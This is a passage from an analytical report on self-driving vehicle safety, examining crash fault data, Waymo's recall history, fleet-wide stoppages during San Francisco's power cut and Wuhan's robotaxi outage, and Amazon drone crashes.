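Teoh and colleagues judged the ADS vehicle to be the main or a possible main contributor in 23 of the 159 more serious crashes (about 14%). Abdel-Aty and Ding found that another vehicle hit the ADS-equipped car in 252 of 319 rear-end crashes. When the ADS-equipped car hit the other vehicle, a person was driving it manually in 72% of cases.

These figures are still good, but they are less remarkable when compared with those for professional human drivers. In Uber's own records for San Francisco in 2020, summarised by Chen and Shladover, the Uber driver was the main cause of 23% of crashes and the other party was the main cause of 55%, with the rest undetermined.

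The same caution applies to ADS operators' narratives, and Jang measured how much their wording can matter. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other one. Jang gave the language model the companies' narratives of these crashes and instructed it to ignore fault and go by the geometry alone. It classified the ADS vehicle as the striking one in only 7. Jang therefore used the coded contact points for the ratio of striking to struck. Teoh and colleagues relied on the narratives, so their 14% may be too low.

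Crashes that other people cause are weak evidence for either side of the dispute over rare conditions. When a distracted driver hits a stopped robotaxi, the weather and light are evidence about that driver's failure rather than the software's. Crashes the software contributed to are better evidence of where it fails, but Teoh and colleagues list only ten for driverless Waymo cars. Even if seven of the ten had happened in conditions that everyone agreed were rare, the true share of such crashes that happen in rare conditions could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

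Leaving out all the other crashes would also be a mistake, because a car that runs a red light at high speed is itself a rare condition for the robotaxi in its path. Whether the software should have coped depends on how much time it had to react, which counts of who struck whom don't show.

### Fault in rain and darkness

Videos can help researchers judge fault without a company's narrative. For *SAVeD*, Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) searched more than 300,000 social-media videos using phrases such as "ADAS crash" (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems) and "self-driving vehicle near miss". They kept 2,119 clips filmed from cars with driver assistance: 1,040 collisions, 602 near misses and 477 errors that the driver corrected. For the crashes, they recorded the weather, the light and whether the assisted car was at fault.

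Researchers can use these labels to compare the share of crashes in which the assisted car was at fault in rain or darkness with the share in clear daylight. The comparison doesn't require mileage data because it only includes crashes. For the same reason, it can't show whether crashes are more frequent in the rain.

The larger problem is selection, as it is with databases built from news reports. A recording is found only if someone saves it, thinks it worth posting and describes it in words that match the search. Suppose the assisted car is at fault in 30% of crashes in all weather. In clear weather, drivers post one crash in 100, regardless of fault. In rain, they still post one in 100 of the crashes where the car was at fault, but only one in 400 of the rest, because the footage is murky and dull. The posted videos would then show the car at fault in 63% of crashes in rain and 30% in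 clear weather, even though weather had no effect on how often it was at fault.

Zhai and colleagues also discarded low-quality clips, and rain and darkness both reduce video quality. Any difference in fault in such a collection could therefore come from the cars, the drivers who post clips, or the quality filter. The result also wouldn't apply directly to a driverless service, because these cars had a human supervisor. The 477 corrected errors are still valuable because crash reports leave such mistakes out. If cars automatically saved a recording after every collision or sudden takeover, the data would still include corrected errors and would avoid most of the selection bias.

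## What recalls and investigations show about repeated failures

Crash rates can show that a fleet is getting safer, but they seldom show whether a particular repair worked. Recall filings are better evidence for that because the company describes the fault, the events that revealed it and the repair. Waymo has the longest public series of recalls from one mature fleet, with four between February 2024 and December 2025 and at least four more in 2026.

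| Filed | Vehicles | Condition | Events described | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Pickup on tow, backwards and at an angle | 2 collisions | Software |
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole inside the edges of an alley | 1 collision | Software and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions | Software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school bus with red lights or stop arm | 12 citations | Software |
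| Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded lane on a faster road | 1 car drove into water | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | 13 entries | Software, closure data and more remote assistance |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lane | 11 entries | No freeway driving until new software is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police officer directing traffic by hand | 1 collision | Software |

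Waymo's driverless cars run much the same software, so a fault in it affects nearly all of them. The number of vehicles in each recall therefore mostly reflects the size of the fleet, and the tenfold rise from 444 to 4,488 doesn't mean the faults became more serious.

### Which of the conditions were rare

What was rare in Waymo's training data is again partly a guess, while rarity on the road is easier to judge.

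| Condition | Classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | Rare on the road | High |
| Utility pole | Rare combination of ordinary features, plus a map error | Moderate |
| Gates and chains | Common on the road, perhaps rare in the training data | Moderate |
| School bus | Common on the road; two design rules conflicted | High for the cause in the filing, low for later incidents |
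| Flooded road | Rare on the road; the design allowed the wrong response | High for rarity, moderate for the design |
| Freeway construction zone | Common on the road, perhaps rare in the training data | Moderate |
| Closed freeway lane | Mostly common on the road | Low, because Waymo has not explained the cause |
| Hand signals | Rare combination, perhaps missing from the specification | Moderate |

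According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane. The pickup extended at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo called such a configuration "exceptionally rare". Because both collisions involved the same unusual arrangement of vehicles, the second adds little evidence about how often that arrangement occurs.

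The utility pole is a corner case in the strict sense. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep clear.

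If each of the four conditions held independently in one in 20 encounters with a pole, all four would coincide once in 160,000 encounters, though each condition was ordinary. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reports that wooden poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road, and that the car hit one at 8 mph while pulling over. As part of the remedy, Waymo added the missing road edges so that the map met its own specification, which suggests that the company had foreseen the hazard but mapped the alley incorrectly.

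Waymo's cars have repeatedly hit gates and chains, which are common at car parks and private drives. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 that NHTSA identified, and nine more that Waymo reported later. The software detected the barrier poorly in some cases and responded poorly in others. Waymo says it already knew about the problem when NHTSA began asking in May 2024. It released the software it counts as the remedy that November, 23 months after the first of these collisions. The last collision happened during the seven-week rollout, so it may have involved a car still running the old version. Waymo claims the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gives no rate.

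Rare conditions account for three of the eight recalls, or four if the utility pole case is included, but they account for a smaller share of events. Gates, school buses, construction zones and closed lanes produced 52 of the 57 events in the first table, about 91%. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the total mixes collisions with traffic citations and wrong turns into closed lanes. Counting recalls gives more support to the rare-state view than counting events does, because a rare fault can lead to a recall after one event, while a common fault keeps producing events until someone repairs it.

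### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car was in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down but drove on.

The car's perception system worked at least in part, but the car then chose the wrong action. A network trained on too few floods might instead have mistaken the water for wet tarmac. Waymo says the defect is limited to faster roads but does not explain why. Stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, so the planning software may have required stronger evidence of danger before stopping there. If so, training on more pictures of floods would help only by raising the software's confidence in a hazard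 it had already partly detected. A rule to stop before any water the car cannot assess would work without more pictures, but it would cause some needless stops.

Waymo responded the same day by barring its cars from more places and weather conditions where they might encounter a flooded high-speed road. This protects passengers but leaves the software no better at handling floods. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

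### School buses before and after the repair

A software update introduced the fault behind the school-bus recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After it reached most of the fleet in mid-September, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to make room.

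The rule about priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, and became dangerous only in combination with the new predictions. Perrow described this kind of interaction. This interaction also violates the simplifying assumption in test-and-fix that changing one part of a system does not affect the failure rates of the others.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. The August release probably wasn't the only cause, however, so the repair may not have been as fast as these dates suggest. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six passings since May, and an August release cannot explain one in the spring. Waymo's chronology also mentions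 "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that its cars sometimes did so before.

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in December that the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers". By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, one of them moments after a student crossed in front of the car. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school. At least five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

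Those five are weak evidence against the repair. NHTSA knew of all 19 by 24 November, when Topka (2025) of the agency emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix in place (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The five therefore happened during the rollout or within a week of its end, and some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

The two incidents that NTSB lists in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 are harder to dismiss. In the first, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active, a cause that the software update did not address. The second involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* describes cars still passing Austin's buses after several attempts to correct the problem.

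On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether a recall's remedy works. In its summary, NHTSA refers to "a large number" of incidents without giving a total, and says most of those it identified happened after 17 November 2025. If the total includes the 12 citations in Waymo's filing, at least 13 incidents must have happened after the repair.

However, the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period after the repair lasted almost a year and included roughly 35 weeks of school. If there were 12 incidents before the repair and 24 after it, two-thirds would have happened after the repair, yet the number per school week would have fallen by about half.

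Waymo replied in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The 12 citations in the recall filing came within about seven weeks. At that pace, Waymo would have received about 34 more in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, so chance cannot explain why it received none. Schools or police may have issued fewer citations for the same behaviour, and not every incident leads to one. But the Austin bus in the NTSB's account carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, so violations there should be fairly easy to document.

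The most likely explanation is that the November 2025 update fixed one cause and left others, which Waymo dealt with over the following months. If so, a mature company needed about half a year to fix an everyday failure it knew about. This matters to the rare-state view because one common fault that is hard to fix can outweigh thousands of rare ones.

Peña's comparison with human drivers may be true, but citation counts are not enough to tell. School Bus Fleet cites reporting that Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. If there were 5,000 violations and Waymo's cars committed 20, Waymo's share would be 0.4%. Its cars would have done better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.4% of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo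 car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed for Waymo's side of this comparison.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried at least twice to stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April 2026 and entered construction zones that had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

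The reported causes were that Waymo's software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

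*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents, but the state's DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were in the zones the cars entered.

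Waymo has not made the causes public, so it is unclear whether this was the old fault or a new one. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the June recall as being for a similar issue, and the DMV's reference to "recurring incursions" also suggests the old fault. But at least one incident behind the ban was different, because it involved a Waymo car trying to get around a California Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic.

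Hogan explains this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, so that nobody passes while crews clear debris or an accident ahead. His first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. He concludes that robotaxis are good at normal driving but struggle with the unexpected. This rare-state view fits the traffic break better than the construction zones, because roadworks are routine on freeways.

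Waymo lists no incidents in the 14 weeks between its return to freeways and 1 October, and then 11 in 40 days. At that later rate, the first 14 weeks would have had about 27. Either Waymo left earlier incidents out of the filing, or something changed in the autumn, perhaps the software, the amount of roadworks or the distance its cars drove on freeways. If a later update undid part of the repair, this case would resemble that of the school buses.

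Waymo's freeway service is still new, although its city service is not. Its driverless cars did not use freeways during the years covered by the insurance-industry comparison, and new conditions can bring back early failures. That could explain the events in April and May. It is a weaker excuse for what happened in October, when Waymo's engineers already had 13 recorded examples of the same behaviour.

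### Why nobody can tell whether rare repairs hold

The crash that led to the hand-signal recall happened on 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a brief summary of the filing. A Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

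A driver knows that an order to stop still applies when the officer is briefly out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had a comparable weakness, because it discarded an object's past positions whenever it relabelled the object. In both cases, engineers could have written a rule to keep the information without foreseeing the particular scene. Waymo's update reached the whole fleet on 6 November, according to The Straits Times, six months after the crash.

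No repeat is known, but this is almost no evidence that the repair worked. By the spring, Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles without a driver. If the unrepaired software would cause such a crash once every 170 million miles on average, the fleet would need to drive about 510 million miles without another one to show with 95% confidence that the repair had lowered the rate at all. At Waymo's late-2025 rate of 2 million miles a week, this would take almost five years.

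Self-driving cars encounter school buses and roadworks so often that a failed repair becomes apparent within weeks. The public record of failed repairs therefore consists almost entirely of failures in common conditions, and it would even if repairs to rare faults failed just as often. For the towed pickup and the hidden officer, the best available evidence that the repairs worked is whatever Waymo learned by recreating the scene in simulation or on a test track.

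### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, after four crashes in which the software was engaged and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA set out to determine whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond suitably, and whether Tesla had made changes that affected the software's performance in such conditions.

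Of the three conditions, low sun is common in much of the United States, fog depends on the region and season, and few drivers outside the deserts encounter dust storms. Investigators chose the four crashes because visibility was poor, so the crashes cannot show how much poor visibility raises the risk per mile.

Tesla's software relies on cameras, and glare that blinds a camera can also dazzle the driver who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, so both safeguards may fail together. Waymo's car in San Antonio had detected the hazard and could have stopped, but a car that doesn't detect how little its cameras can see won't respond by slowing down or warning its driver.

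### When companies file

The date of a recall shows when a company decided to file, which can be long after the fault appeared. In five of its eight recalls, Waymo had installed the new software on its whole fleet before filing. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires a filing for a safety defect even if the company has already fixed it. In the recall concerning gates and chains, Waymo filed more than four months after completing the repair and a year after NHTSA had opened its investigation.

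NHTSA's attention also affects which faults appear in the series. Waymo considered the towed pickup a low-severity problem that would rarely recur, and it discussed the collisions with the agency five times before deciding to file. Media reports prompted the first school-bus investigation. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses, so what the company counts as a defect may depend partly on how people drive.

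For these reasons, and because companies may repair common faults without a recall, the share of recalls that involve rare conditions is a poor estimate of the share of the fleet's failures that do. The filings are more useful for tracking one fault over time. Each gives the date by which the company says it had repaired the fault, so later incidents of the same kind can be used to check that claim. Waymo has said it favours further talks on how recall procedures should apply to software it can keep updating, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The filings would be more useful if companies amended each one a year later with the number of repeat incidents and the number of times their cars had met the condition.

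## When one unusual event reaches a whole fleet

Calculations of failure rates usually assume that failures are independent, meaning that one car's failure doesn't change the odds of another's. That is reasonable for a rare situation that one car meets at a time, such as a pickup truck being towed. In a power cut, however, every robotaxi in the district may reach a dark traffic light within minutes. Cars with the same software tend to respond alike, while human drivers respond in different ways. The cars also share remote assistants and mobile networks, which can fail for all of them at once.

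### The same average and a different worst day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars in one city, and each car has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If stalls are independent, one car stalling doesn't change the chance that another will. If all stalls have a common cause, no car stalls on 999 days out of 1,000, and every car stalls on the remaining day.

| Over 1,000 days | Independent stalls | Shared stalls |
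|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no stall | about 368 | 999 |
| Worst day | probably 5 or 6 stalls | 1,000 stalls |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | 1 | about 32 |

If the company had ten recovery crews and each needed an hour per car, it could clear the worst day of independent stalls in about an hour, but the shared stall would take 100 hours.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. For *n* cars that each stall with probability *p*, the variance of the daily number is

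np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always stall together. A correlation of 0.01 means that when one car stalls, the chance that any other particular car stalls that day rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Nobody would notice that by watching two cars, but across 1,000 cars it multiplies the variance by 11, and across 10,000 cars by about 101.

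### San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go.

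Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's utilities regulator that a car waits at the junction until an assistant answers, which usually happens promptly. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, drawing on fire, police and emergency-dispatch records.

| Time | Company's account | City records |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals detected | |
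| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Some cars start returning to depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's emergency hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
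| 5:43 pm | | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue; ten minutes later one is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | |
| 6–8 pm | | Reports of incidents peak |

The two accounts differ about when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours, but at 2:20 pm one was already blocking firefighters on the street to the fire that had cut the power. Most of the fleet could still have been working well at that point.

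Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals in its summary of a March hearing. The summary also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo says some of the stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, since traffic was bad everywhere. Even if dark lights caused all of them, the cars crossed more than four dark lights for every long stop.

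### How the requests piled up

A cautious question from one car is a small burden, but all the cars send their questions to the same group of people. At the hearing, Waymo revealed that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

Suppose all 70 are available and each request takes two minutes (an invented figure; Waymo has not published the real one). They can then answer 35 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If requests rise by a third, to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the suspension, 275 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of about eight minutes.

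The delays can also lead to more delays, because a car waiting at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymo cars. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis that day and points out that somebody may need to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the software and the assistants treat every car as a separate case. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, mentions six Waymo cars blocking one junction and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

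Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was young, and that they worked well in smaller power cuts. With ten times as many cars on the road, the same power cut produces about ten times as many requests, so a safeguard that had worked before could fail because the fleet had grown.

The emergency hotline had the same weakness. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. In June 2025, dispatchers had already needed five calls and a text from the mayor before Waymo dealt with a problem. In December the mayor again wrote to Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reproduces his 5:46 pm message about a car blocking a fire engine and her 8:24 pm assurance that all the locations were clear.

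Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the day looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's changes mostly fit that diagnosis. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems, but it declined to say when it would have more capacity or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

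### Fireworks and a network failure

The next mass stoppage in San Francisco followed the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate, stranded dozens of Waymo cars. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reports no injuries. Fireworks traffic is a small share of driving time, but it comes on a known date every year, so an operator can keep its cars away or send them in fully charged.

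The largest known case outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Estimates of the Wuhan fleet range from about 400 cars (星岛头条, *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照*, 2026) to more than 1,000 (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so 100 cars would be roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fleet.

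Some of the cars stopped on elevated highways. One passenger told reporters that he sat for nearly two hours while lorries sped past on both sides, and that neither the emergency button nor the screen telephone brought help, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. The doors opened, but passengers there had good reason to stay inside. Police reported no injuries. A later article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), claims that several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes a video that appeared to show a collision.

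Police called the cause of the Wuhan outage a "system failure", and Baidu has not published anything more specific. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars were more likely to have lost communication with the company's servers than to have developed many separate faults. If he is right, the trigger was a rare condition in Baidu's own system rather than anything unusual on the road. The same failure may also have disabled the main safeguard, because a car that has lost its connection cannot get advice from a remote assistant.

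Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that each car made a "safe stop", and that the designers of this response may not have considered what happens when many cars stop together. Stopping is often the best available choice for a single car with a fault, but a hundred cars stopped on a ring road create a different kind of hazard. A Chinese national standard, drafted by June 2026, would accordingly require automated cars to control themselves sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技.

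Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences to any company in April and resumed only after an industry-wide safety review, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go's Wuhan service reopened in August after a closure of about four months, mostly in suburban districts with simpler roads, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

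### Parking the fleet before a storm

An operator can also stop its whole fleet on purpose. Waymo had restricted where its cars could go in bad weather after the San Antonio flood that led to its recall, but on 20 May 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck. According to EVWire, Waymo said this was partly because the water rose faster than the National Weather Service issued alerts. When a safeguard relies on public alerts, a late alert affects every car in the city.

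Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* also lists San Antonio, where service was already paused, and Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* adds Nashville. The Texas halt was a precaution against forecast storms, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

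It makes sense to park self-driving cars in Texas after one gets stuck in Georgia only because they run much the same software. When a human driver misjudges a flood in Atlanta, we learn very little about drivers in Houston. Cars with shared software can have the same fault, so an operator that acts on the first incident can prevent others. But parking the whole fleet leaves every passenger without the service at the same time, perhaps when buses and taxis are also disrupted.

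The opposite problem occurred on November 18, when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and Waymo paused its service at about 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that seemed unable or unwilling to drive through water. Stopping is safer for passengers than driving into floodwater, but a storm floods many streets at once, so needless stops also happen at the same time.

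### Which days a yearly average hides

San Francisco recorded 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, and six on the Saturday before. If every other Saturday of the year also had six, the power cut would raise the Saturday average from 6 to about 6.7. The annual figures would show a slightly bad year, but they wouldn't identify the evening when an ambulance was 40 minutes late.

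The same records can support the view that most incidents happen in ordinary traffic. If six incidents a day were typical, the other 364 days of the year would add up to about 2,200, compared with 42 on the day of the power cut. That estimate is weak because it relies on a single Saturday, and the city says its staff undercounted incidents on 20 December because they were busy with the emergency. Still, the true count for the power cut would have to be about fifty times the recorded one to exceed the total for the rest of the year. Shared failures are much better evidence that rare conditions cause the worst days than that they cause most incidents.

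Adding up incidents also assumes that they do equal harm wherever and whenever they happen. Drivers, buses and fire engines can get around one blocked street on each of 42 evenings, but they may have no way around 42 blocked streets on a single evening when the traffic lights are out and 911 calls are about 40% above average. Judged by harm, the shared stall in the earlier example is far worse than 1,000 separate ones, although the average is the same.

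Crash statistics miss nearly all of this, as they miss most cases of cars getting stuck. Neither Waymo nor the city describes any injury that the cars caused on 20 December, and neither says how the delay affected the ambulance's patient. Someone who counts only injuries in collisions could leave out a day that a fire chief may consider the most important in the record. Both can be right if they state which harm they are measuring.

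A long safety record is also weaker evidence about events that affect a whole fleet at once. Waymo pointed to more than 100 million driverless miles when it explained the power cut, but a power cut that affects a thousand cars in one city is still only one event. The relevant exposure is days of operation, added up across separate cities. If a fleet-wide stall has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day, a company has a 69% chance of going a year without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the daily chance is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 days without a stall, or more than eight years in one city, however many cars the company runs there. Ten cities with separate power grids would reach that total in ten months, though they would still share the company's servers.

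San Francisco's officials have therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises with public agencies to test those plans, because power cuts and earthquakes are certain to come, even if people call them "edge cases" or "novel challenges". In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman similarly argues that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. A company can produce part of that proof without a disaster by sending its remote assistants simulated requests from 800 cars on a quiet afternoon and measuring how long the last car waits.

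## Evidence from drones, industrial robots and surgical robots

Most of the rare conditions described so far were in a car's surroundings, such as a flooded road or a police officer hidden by traffic. The machine itself can also be in a rare mode of operation, as on a first flight with new software or when a factory robot moves while a technician repairs it. TuSimple's truck was in such a mode when its half-started computer held an old steering command.

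A neural network may do badly in surroundings missing from its training data, but a rare operating mode can lead to an injury even if the machine has no learned parts. Most factory and surgical robots in the published accident studies have no learned parts, so their records can help test whether accidents cluster in rare conditions, but not whether learning causes the clustering.

### Two drones that switched off in the air

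Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like a small aeroplane and drops packages of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet. Amazon says it trained the perception system to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, so the drone relies partly on machine learning.

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut off their propellers in mid-air and crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first drone had dropped a package at a mock house and was coming in to land when it cut its power at 217 feet. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet. Lidar readings had wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software shut down the propellers as it would after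 a landing.

Sources disagree about whether rain contributed. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported light rain that morning and a software update that had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention rain. A light shower can miss a weather station, so the accounts may be compatible, but they agree only on the update as a cause.

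DroneDJ reported that Amazon had tested the MK30 for light rain, so rain would have been foreseeable. The fault in the new software appeared either in that rain or during an ordinary landing in dry weather. In both cases the rare element was the recent update, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a trained network misread the scene.

The MK30 also lacked a safeguard from the previous model, the MK27, which had two metal prongs that pressed in when it touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27's software accepted a landing only if at least two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) agreed, so a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers. Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors. It also said it now uses several sensor inputs so that one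 wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident.

CHIRP (2025), a British reporting programme for aviation safety, reproduces an official report on a similar crash, in which another operator was testing an update to its drone's flight-control software. The software commanded more thrust than level flight required, and the drone climbed, veered left and hit two unoccupied aircraft. Both this operator and Amazon were testing new software before relying on it, so these crashes are partly evidence that testing finds faults.

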